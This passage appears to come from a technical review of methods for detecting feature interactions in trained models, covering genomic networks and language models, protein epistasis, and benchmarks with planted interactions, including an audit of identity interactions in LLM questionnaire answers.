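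Applying SQUID to BPNet showed that the interaction between Nanog and Sox2 sites also varied with the turn of the helix. This is a useful check on the method of analysis, but it uses the same network, so it adds no new evidence about cells. Seitz and colleagues compared SQUID's scores with laboratory measurements of single mutations at 15 disease-related sites, but nobody checked its pair terms in this way. For one network, the scores had an average correlation of 0.48 with the measured effects, against 0.45 for mutating the bases directly.

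Pair terms are difficult to fit for sequences longer than about 100 bases, since a 100-base sequence already has 4,950 pairs of positions and at least 44,550 pair parameters. For longer sequences, *Interpreting cis-regulatory interactions from large-scale deep neural networks* (2024) treats whole regulatory elements as the features. It finds elements that enhance or silence the gene expression predicted by the neural network Enformer, and describes how they interact in the model.

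### Dependencies in genomic language models

The networks described so far learned from measurements of binding or accessibility, but a genomic language model learns only from genomes, by predicting each base from the bases around it. Tomaz da Silva, Karollus and colleagues (2025), in *Nucleotide dependency analysis of genomic language models detects functional elements*, look for interactions in 14 such models. They change one base to each of its three alternatives and record how much the predicted odds of each possible base at another position change. The largest change is the dependency between the two positions, and the dependencies for all pairs of positions form a map.

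Suppose a model gives a 90% chance of A at one position when there is a T at another, because the two bases pair in the folded RNA. If changing the T to a G lowers the chance of A to 10%, the odds of A fall from 9 to 1/9, a factor of 81. If there were only two possible bases at each position and all the predictions came from one probability distribution over sequences, the logarithm of this factor would be the discrete derivative of the sequence's log-probability, and it would be the same whichever base was changed. In practice, each pair of positions has two scores, one for changing each base. Tomaz da Silva and colleagues use the larger one to predict contacts in RNA.

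The maps recover a good deal of known biology:

- In 172 yeast transfer RNAs, which fold into a well-known shape, the dependencies predicted which bases pair almost perfectly.
- Transcription factor motifs appeared as dense blocks, because a change to any base of a motif affects all the others. A score for such blocks found the bound sites of 68 yeast factors about as well as scanning with motifs that had been derived from binding experiments.
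- The two ends of yeast introns, the segments that cells cut out of RNA, depended on each other more than on similar-looking decoys.

The maps also pointed to previously unknown RNA structures, which experiments confirmed. This and the CRISPR test of BPNet are the clearest cases of an interaction score leading to a laboratory result.

A dependency, however, shows that certain bases tend to occur together in genomes, which is different from an interaction in binding strength. Evolution may have kept the bases together because they work together, but copied DNA can also carry two bases along when neither needs the other. The maps do contain information about function. When the team averaged the effect of each mutation over all other positions, the result matched measured changes in gene activity across 8,635 variants in nine human promoters about as well as the predictions of Borzoi, a network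 trained to predict expression. But this tests the total influence of each base, not its interactions with particular other bases.

In September 2026, *Predicting genome-wide functional constraints with GPN-Star* applied the same analysis to a newer model and found dependencies within binding sites, coding regions and splice sites, again where biologists expected them.

### Is epistasis in proteins mostly low-order?

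Researchers can study interactions more directly in proteins. They can make thousands of variants of one protein, measure how well each works, and calculate the interactions from those measurements without a neural network. *Epistasis facilitates functional evolution in an ancient transcription factor* explains that strong high-order interactions would make a protein's function hard to predict from similar sequences, and could prevent a protein that evolves one mutation at a time from reaching good variants.

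Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024), in *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships*, argue that earlier studies exaggerated high-order epistasis. Many studies describe every variant relative to one reference, usually the natural protein, so their interactions are Möbius coefficients with that protein as the baseline. Errors in individual measurements then accumulate in the high-order terms. Other studies ignored the curved relationship between a protein's underlying properties and the measured output, and ignoring it creates interactions, as in the AP-1 example. Park, Metzger and Thornton's method measures effects relative to the average over all variants and fits the curve at the same time. They reanalysed 20 datasets and concluded that the relationship between a protein's sequence and its function is simpler than people thought.

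Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024), in *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*, reply that the new method is exactly equivalent to the least-squares fits in many of the original studies. A sum of single and pair effects around one reference can be rewritten as a sum of single and pair effects around another reference, or around the average, so fitting either version to the same data by least squares gives the same predictions. The complaint about noise is therefore valid for coefficients calculated directly from a few variants near the reference, but not for a least-squares fit to all the variants.

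Dupic and colleagues say the disagreement is about what the parameters mean, and an example with two mutations shows how large it can be. If the mutations raise the output from 0 to 1 only when they occur together, the whole change is epistasis relative to the natural protein, but single effects account for two thirds of the variance relative to the average of the four variants. The average is the more useful reference for predicting a variant chosen at random. The natural protein is more useful for asking how the protein could evolve from its present form, because it shows that neither mutation alone gives any advantage.

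So "mostly low-order" can be a fair summary of the variance in these measurements but misleading about evolution. The objection about the curve is separate, because changing the reference doesn't remove interactions that come from the scale.

Some methods build in sparsity, which is a different claim from low order. *Epistatic Net allows the sparse spectral regularization of deep neural networks* penalises a network during training for having many sizeable coefficients in a Fourier-type transform. Finding few interactions in such a network is evidence that the protein has few only if the penalty also improves predictions for variants the network has not seen.

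*SHAP zero Explains Genomic Models with Near-zero Marginal Cost* (Tsui, Musharaf and colleagues, 2024) uses sparsity to reduce the computation needed to explain trained networks. SPEX searches for the large Fourier coefficients around one input and must repeat the search for each new input. SHAP zero estimates the large coefficients of the model's function over all possible sequences once, then converts them into Shapley values and Faith-Shap interactions for any sequence with almost no further computation. The models it explains predict the results of gene editing, DNA repair and protein function. The interactions it reports are properties of those models.

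A transform over all sequences weights them equally, and there are about a trillion sequences of just 20 bases. Most of them resemble nothing in the training data, so a large coefficient may reflect how the network extrapolates. To check a predicted interaction between two mutations, a laboratory would need to measure four sequences (one with neither mutation, two with one mutation each, and one with both) on a scale chosen in advance.

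## Testing methods on functions with planted interactions

When researchers can't check interactions in a laboratory, they often build a function or dataset containing interactions they chose, then test which methods find them.

### Two answer keys

Real data come without a list of correct interactions, and human labels describe what people notice rather than what a model uses. Part of the 54-dataset comparison of ProxySHAP with other estimators checks estimates against exact scores. Such a check tests whether an estimator computes its index correctly, but not whether the index describes the model well.

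When researchers plant interactions in a function, they know that function exactly, but a model trained on data from it may have learned something else. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, runs each test on both the true function and the trained model. Every error on the true function comes from the explanation method, whereas errors on the trained model can also come from what the model learned.

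A method can describe a model correctly and still give a wrong picture of the data. In one of Oh's tests, $x_2$ is a near-copy of $x_1$, and trained models rely mainly on one copy. For XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, Oh's method labels $x_2$ inactive for 72% of inputs. This is correct for a model that hardly uses $x_2$, even though $x_2$ carries almost the same information about the target as $x_1$. Models can also contain interactions that are absent from the function they were trained on. Random forests trained on a purely additive function contained small ones.

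Models with similar accuracy can also learn different interactions. In *SAILS*, Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of model on data from one formula. On new data, the models' R² was between 0.80 and 0.82, compared with 0.83 for the formula itself. Yet their method found mostly linear interactions in the support vector machine and no linear ones in the boosted trees. They point out that they can't check these findings, because nobody knows which interactions the models really contain. However, they had restricted two of the models before training to the interactions in the formula, which allowed a partial check. The interactions the method found in those two models were mostly ones the restrictions allowed.

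### Sums of AND terms

The shapiq library of Muschalik and colleagues includes one artificial benchmark, a sum of AND terms. The program draws random groups of features $T_1, T_2, \dots$ and gives each a weight $a_j$. The weights are the Möbius coefficients, so exact scores take almost no computation even with many features. For the Shapley interaction index,

$$I^{\mathrm{Sh}}(S) = \sum_{j:\ S \subseteq T_j} \frac{a_j}{|T_j| - |S| + 1}$$

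Suppose the planted function has two terms, with weight 2 on the group {1, 2} and weight −1 on {2, 3, 4}. The pair {2, 3} then has a Shapley interaction index of −1/2, a Shapley-Taylor score of −1/3 for a maximum order of two, and a Möbius coefficient of 0. Each value is correct under its own definition, so the test can compare estimators of one index but can't show which index is best.

The form of the planted function also favors some estimators. A decision tree can represent an AND with a single nonzero leaf, which makes the task easy for a tree-based surrogate. Results depend on how masks are sampled, too. Masks that keep a random half of the features rarely include every feature in a large AND, but if masks are equally likely to keep any number of features, one in 16 includes all the features in an AND of 15.

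### Languages with fixed rules

Jumelet and Zuidema planted interactions by training small networks to recognise two artificial languages. In one, the first two symbols of a string must be identical and the rest are random. The other consists of correctly nested round and square brackets. The negative examples were valid strings with one symbol changed. The networks had a single layer of 20 units and classified every training and test string correctly. Jumelet and Zuidema argue that they can do this only by relying on the grammatical rules, so the first two symbols must interact, as must each opening bracket and its partner.

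The methods were scored by ranking each symbol's interactions with all the others and recording the position of the correct partner, from 0 for last to 1 for first. A random ranking gives about 0.5. The table shows how the results depend on what replaces a masked symbol.

| Method | Identical symbols: zeros | Identical symbols: valid strings | Identical symbols: corrupted strings | Brackets: zeros | Brackets: other bracket type | Brackets: conditional |
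|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Removing both symbols | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.84 | – |
| Archipelago | 0.30 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 | – |

The choice of what to replace removed symbols with often mattered more than the method. Replacing them with zeros gave poor results throughout, probably because training determines the network's output on strings of symbols but not on strings with zeros in them. With real symbols as replacements, the Shapley-based indices work because only the first two symbols, as a pair, have a nonzero discrete derivative. If the input starts with "aa" and the replacement with "bb", the output is 1 when both symbols are kept, 0 when only one is kept, and 1 when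 neither is, so the derivative is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2.

Replacing each bracket with the other type gave the best results, but this uses knowledge of the grammar and has no counterpart in English. Drawing replacements from valid strings that agree with the kept symbols worked almost as well.

The perfect bracket score for removing both symbols is puzzling. Changing both brackets of a matched pair to the other type leaves the string valid, so the output should hardly fall, while changing two unrelated brackets should make it fall sharply. The correct pair can therefore come first only if small falls rank highest, which is the reverse of the printed rule. Archipelago and Integrated Hessians consistently failed on the brackets, but each reached 1.00 in the other language with one choice of replacement, so Jumelet and Zuidema's conclusion that both methods consistently fail is too broad.

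### Eight formulas at both levels

Oh's benchmark uses eight formulas of eight features, including $x_1+x_2+5x_3x_4$, $10x_1x_2x_3$ and an XOR. One formula is purely additive, to test whether methods report interactions that don't exist. The features are independent and uniform between 0 and 1 in all but one formula. Oh's method takes the discrete derivative of a pair with all other features at their actual values, and averages it over 200 rows of data that supply replacement values for the pair. The table shows the share of true pairs among the top $k$ for a single input, where $k$ is the number of true pairs, averaged over the seven formulas with interactions.

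| Method | True function | Random forest | XGBoost | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh's method | 0.998 | 0.891 | 0.911 | 0.856 |
| n-Shapley values | 1.000 | 0.944 | 0.943 | 0.948 |
| Exact tree interaction scores | – | 0.906 | 0.912 | – |

Oh reports that his own method is slightly less accurate than n-Shapley values on trained models, which makes the comparison more credible. The tree scores involve no sampling, so they miss true pairs because of the trained models or because a pair has little effect on some inputs. When Oh averaged the scores over the test inputs, all three methods ranked the true pairs first for every formula and model.

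The H statistic also did so for the true functions and the random forests, but its precision fell to 0.54 for XGBoost and 0.15 for the neural network. This is probably because H can be close to 1 for a pair with a tiny joint effect, such as two features that the formula ignores but the trained model uses slightly.

Some of the results follow from Oh's definition of an interaction. For a term $c\,x_ix_j$, the correct score is $c(x_i-\mu_i)(x_j-\mu_j)$, where $\mu_i$ and $\mu_j$ are the features' means. For $5x_3x_4$, where both means are 0.5, the score is 0.8 when both features are 0.9 and zero when $x_3$ changes to 0.5. Masking with a baseline of zero would give 4.05 and 2.25 for the same inputs, so a method that uses a zero baseline would fail this part of the test even if its scores were correct for that baseline.

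Another formula outputs $4x_1x_2$ if $x_5$ is above 0.5 and $x_1$ otherwise. When $x_5$ is 0.3, changing $x_2$ has no effect, whatever the value of $x_1$. Oh's method therefore gives the pair {1, 2} a score of zero, which is correct for this prediction, but the answer key lists the pair as interacting for every input. n-Shapley values find the pair because they also average over cases where $x_5$ has been replaced. Such ties at zero would lower the average AUC of Oh's method on the true functions to about 0.988, close to the reported 0.990.

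In the formula with correlated features, $x_1$ and $x_3$ have a correlation of about 0.8, and the only interaction is $5x_3x_4$. Conditional masking, which draws replacement values from similar rows instead of the whole dataset, lowered the precision of Oh's method to 0.79 for the random forest and 0.84 for XGBoost. The test puts conditional masking at a disadvantage because only interactions in the formula count as correct, while correlations in the data also produce interaction scores under this method.

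Oh also tested whether scores reveal how two features interact. Suppose a function outputs 1 if $x_1$ or $x_2$ is above 0.5, and both features are above 0.5. The pair's score is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25, because either feature alone is enough to make the output 1. If the function instead requires both to be above 0.5 and only $x_1$ is, the score is 0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25 = −0.25, but now the score is negative because $x_2$ blocks the effect of $x_1$. A rule that used only a feature's own score and its pair score never distinguished these cases. Oh's method also checks whether the remaining features produce the effect without $x_1$, and it identified about three quarters of each case. The same check applied to n-Shapley values worked at least as well, with an accuracy of 0.88 to 0.91 across all types of case, compared with 0.86 to 0.88 for Oh's method.

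### Correlation and interaction strength

SAILS examines one feature at a time. It divides the feature's range into intervals, measures how much the output changes across the interval for each row, and fits a sum of one-feature curves to these changes. For $x_1^3 + x_2 + 0.5x_1x_2$, the slope in $x_1$ is $3x_1^2 + 0.5x_2$, so rows with the same $x_1$ differ in slope only because of $x_2$.

The main test used true functions of nine features, in which five features interact with $x_1$ and three have no effect. SAILS found the interactions with few false alarms, even though one irrelevant feature had a correlation of 0.85 with $x_1$. Three-way terms raised the number of false alarms only slightly. SAILS also classifies the shape of each interaction. It did this perfectly for independent features and pairwise terms, but its test for whether an interaction is a product of two curves failed with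 correlated features or three-way terms. The simplest test function is a sum of pairwise terms, which is what SAILS assumes. The results show that SAILS works under these conditions, but Heiß and colleagues ran no competing method to compare it with.

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, control correlation and interaction separately. Eight normally distributed features all have the same correlation $\rho$ with one another, and the function is

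$$f = \kappa\bigl(\sqrt{1-\tau}\,A + \sqrt{\tau}\,H\bigr)$$

$A$ is a sum of one-feature curves, and $H$ is $x_1x_2 + x_3x_4 + 0.8x_5x_6$. $A$ and $H$ each have variance 1, and the constant $\kappa$ sets the overall scale. If $\rho$ is zero, the interactions account for exactly a share $\tau$ of the variance. Selbæk and Hammer varied $\tau$ from 0 to 0.75 with independent features, then raised $\rho$ to 0.85 with $\tau$ fixed at 0.2.

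They used this design to test explanations made of one-feature curves, adding up the curves to get a prediction and measuring how well it matched the model on new data. They prove that when features are independent, the sum of partial dependence curves is the best possible additive summary, so any remaining error comes from interactions. SHAP did slightly worse than partial dependence in that case, as the proof implies, but did best on the 13 real datasets, where features are dependent.

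The two settings are independent of each other only while $\rho$ is zero. With correlated features, one-feature curves can imitate a product. For two such features, the best sum of curves reproduces a share

$$\frac{4\rho^2}{(1+\rho^2)^2}$$

of the variance of $x_1x_2$. That is 30% for a correlation of 0.3, 78% for 0.6 and 97% for 0.85. By Friedman and Popescu's definition the interaction is the same in every case, because the effect of $x_1$ always depends on $x_2$. By Hooker's generalised functional ANOVA it has almost disappeared at 0.85. A benchmark with strongly correlated features therefore has to state which definition its answer key uses.

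### Counting false alarms

Audits of language models can also test for interactions, by checking whether a model treats a combination of identities differently from what the separate identities would predict. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) had models rate 10,000 invented people on 82 questionnaire items. The descriptions combined six attributes, including gender, religion and caste, and the audit covered 738 pairs of attribute values. It looked for interactions in average answers over many people, not in single predictions.

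To test methods on data with known interactions, they rebuilt the answers of three models. Each new answer was the overall average, plus the average effect of each of the person's attributes, plus the unexplained remainder of the original answer with a random sign. This keeps the separate effects and removes the interactions, so any interaction a method finds is a false alarm. They then planted interactions by shifting the answers for everyone with a chosen pair of attributes.

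A common rule in audits flags a combination of attributes if the model's ratings for it are farther from the average than its ratings for either attribute alone. Suppose a model rates women 3 points higher on anxiety and Muslims 4 points higher on depression. If the effects add, Muslim women are √(3² + 4²) = 5 points from the average, so the rule flags the combination even though the attributes don't interact. With the usual significance test, whose null hypothesis is that identity has no effect, the rule raised an average of 66 false alarms per dataset. Rahul and colleagues' own method, ADDIS, measures the distance from the sum of the separate effects and averaged 0.09. With a corrected significance test, the common rule raised almost no false alarms but found only 32% of the planted interactions, while ADDIS found 84%.

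How well each method did depended on the direction of the planted shift. In the example above, an extra 1.5 points in the same direction as the combined effect moves the Muslim woman from 5 to 6.5 points away, while the same shift at a right angle moves her only to 5.2. When the planted shifts were small, the corrected common rule found 43% of those in the same direction and ADDIS found 38%. At a right angle, the common rule found none and ADDIS found 53%. When an interaction affected only one questionnaire item, a separate regression for each item found 97% and ADDIS found 53%, but about half of the interactions the regressions flagged were false.

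Rounding the answers to whole numbers, as on a real questionnaire, made every method less reliable. Suppose the answer is 1.3 with neither attribute and each attribute adds 0.3. The unrounded answers are 1.3, 1.6, 1.6 and 1.9, which have no interaction, but the rounded answers are 1, 2, 2 and 2, which have a discrete derivative of −1. On rounded answers with no planted interaction, ADDIS raised at least one false alarm in 20% of datasets, and the published alternatives did so in 73% to 100%. Some of these alarms are correct about the rounded answers, which is another instance of the scale problem.

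ADDIS has some advantages in this test, but the gap in false alarms is too large for them to explain. The random signs make the noise symmetric, as ADDIS's significance test assumes, and the main planted patterns spread over many items, which suits its use of a single distance across all items.

### From small formulas to large networks

Like the ten functions used to test Neural Interaction Detection, most of these formulas have ten features or fewer. Eight features form only 28 pairs, so a method that wrongly flags one pair in a thousand would look perfect in most such tests. In a 1,000-word document, it would flag about 500 false pairs. Oh also planted five interacting pairs among up to 200 features. The exact tree scores placed 80% to 84% of the pairs in the top five with up to 100 features. With 200 features, they placed 74% there, and Oh's method found 61%.

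Jumelet and Zuidema tested whether success on small problems carries over to a larger language model. They applied the same methods to RoBERTa, trained to judge whether English sentences are acceptable, and checked whether each word interacted most with the word it depends on grammatically. Replacing masked words with zeros had done badly in the artificial languages, but here it gave some of the best scores, 0.75 for the Shapley interaction index and 0.74 for Shapley-Taylor. Integrated Hessians scored only 0.58 with zeros and 0.52 with padding tokens, while removing both words scored 0.76 with padding tokens.

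One possible explanation is that the choice of replacement doesn't carry over from small networks to large ones. Another is that RoBERTa relies less on grammatical links than the test assumes. The test can't distinguish between them because nobody planted the grammar in RoBERTa. To help distinguish them, a researcher could plant a rule in a model of that size by training it on sentences whose labels depend on a chosen combination of words, confirm on new sentences that the model follows the rule, and only then compare the interaction methods.

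Selbæk and Hammer also tested the measures that researchers use when the correct explanation is unknown. They damaged explanations by shuffling the values of each curve or adding noise to them, then checked whether six quality measures gave the damaged versions worse scores. Infidelity, an established measure, did not penalise the shuffled explanations. Two others, which reward explanations that concentrate on few features, scored the damaged explanation better than the original.
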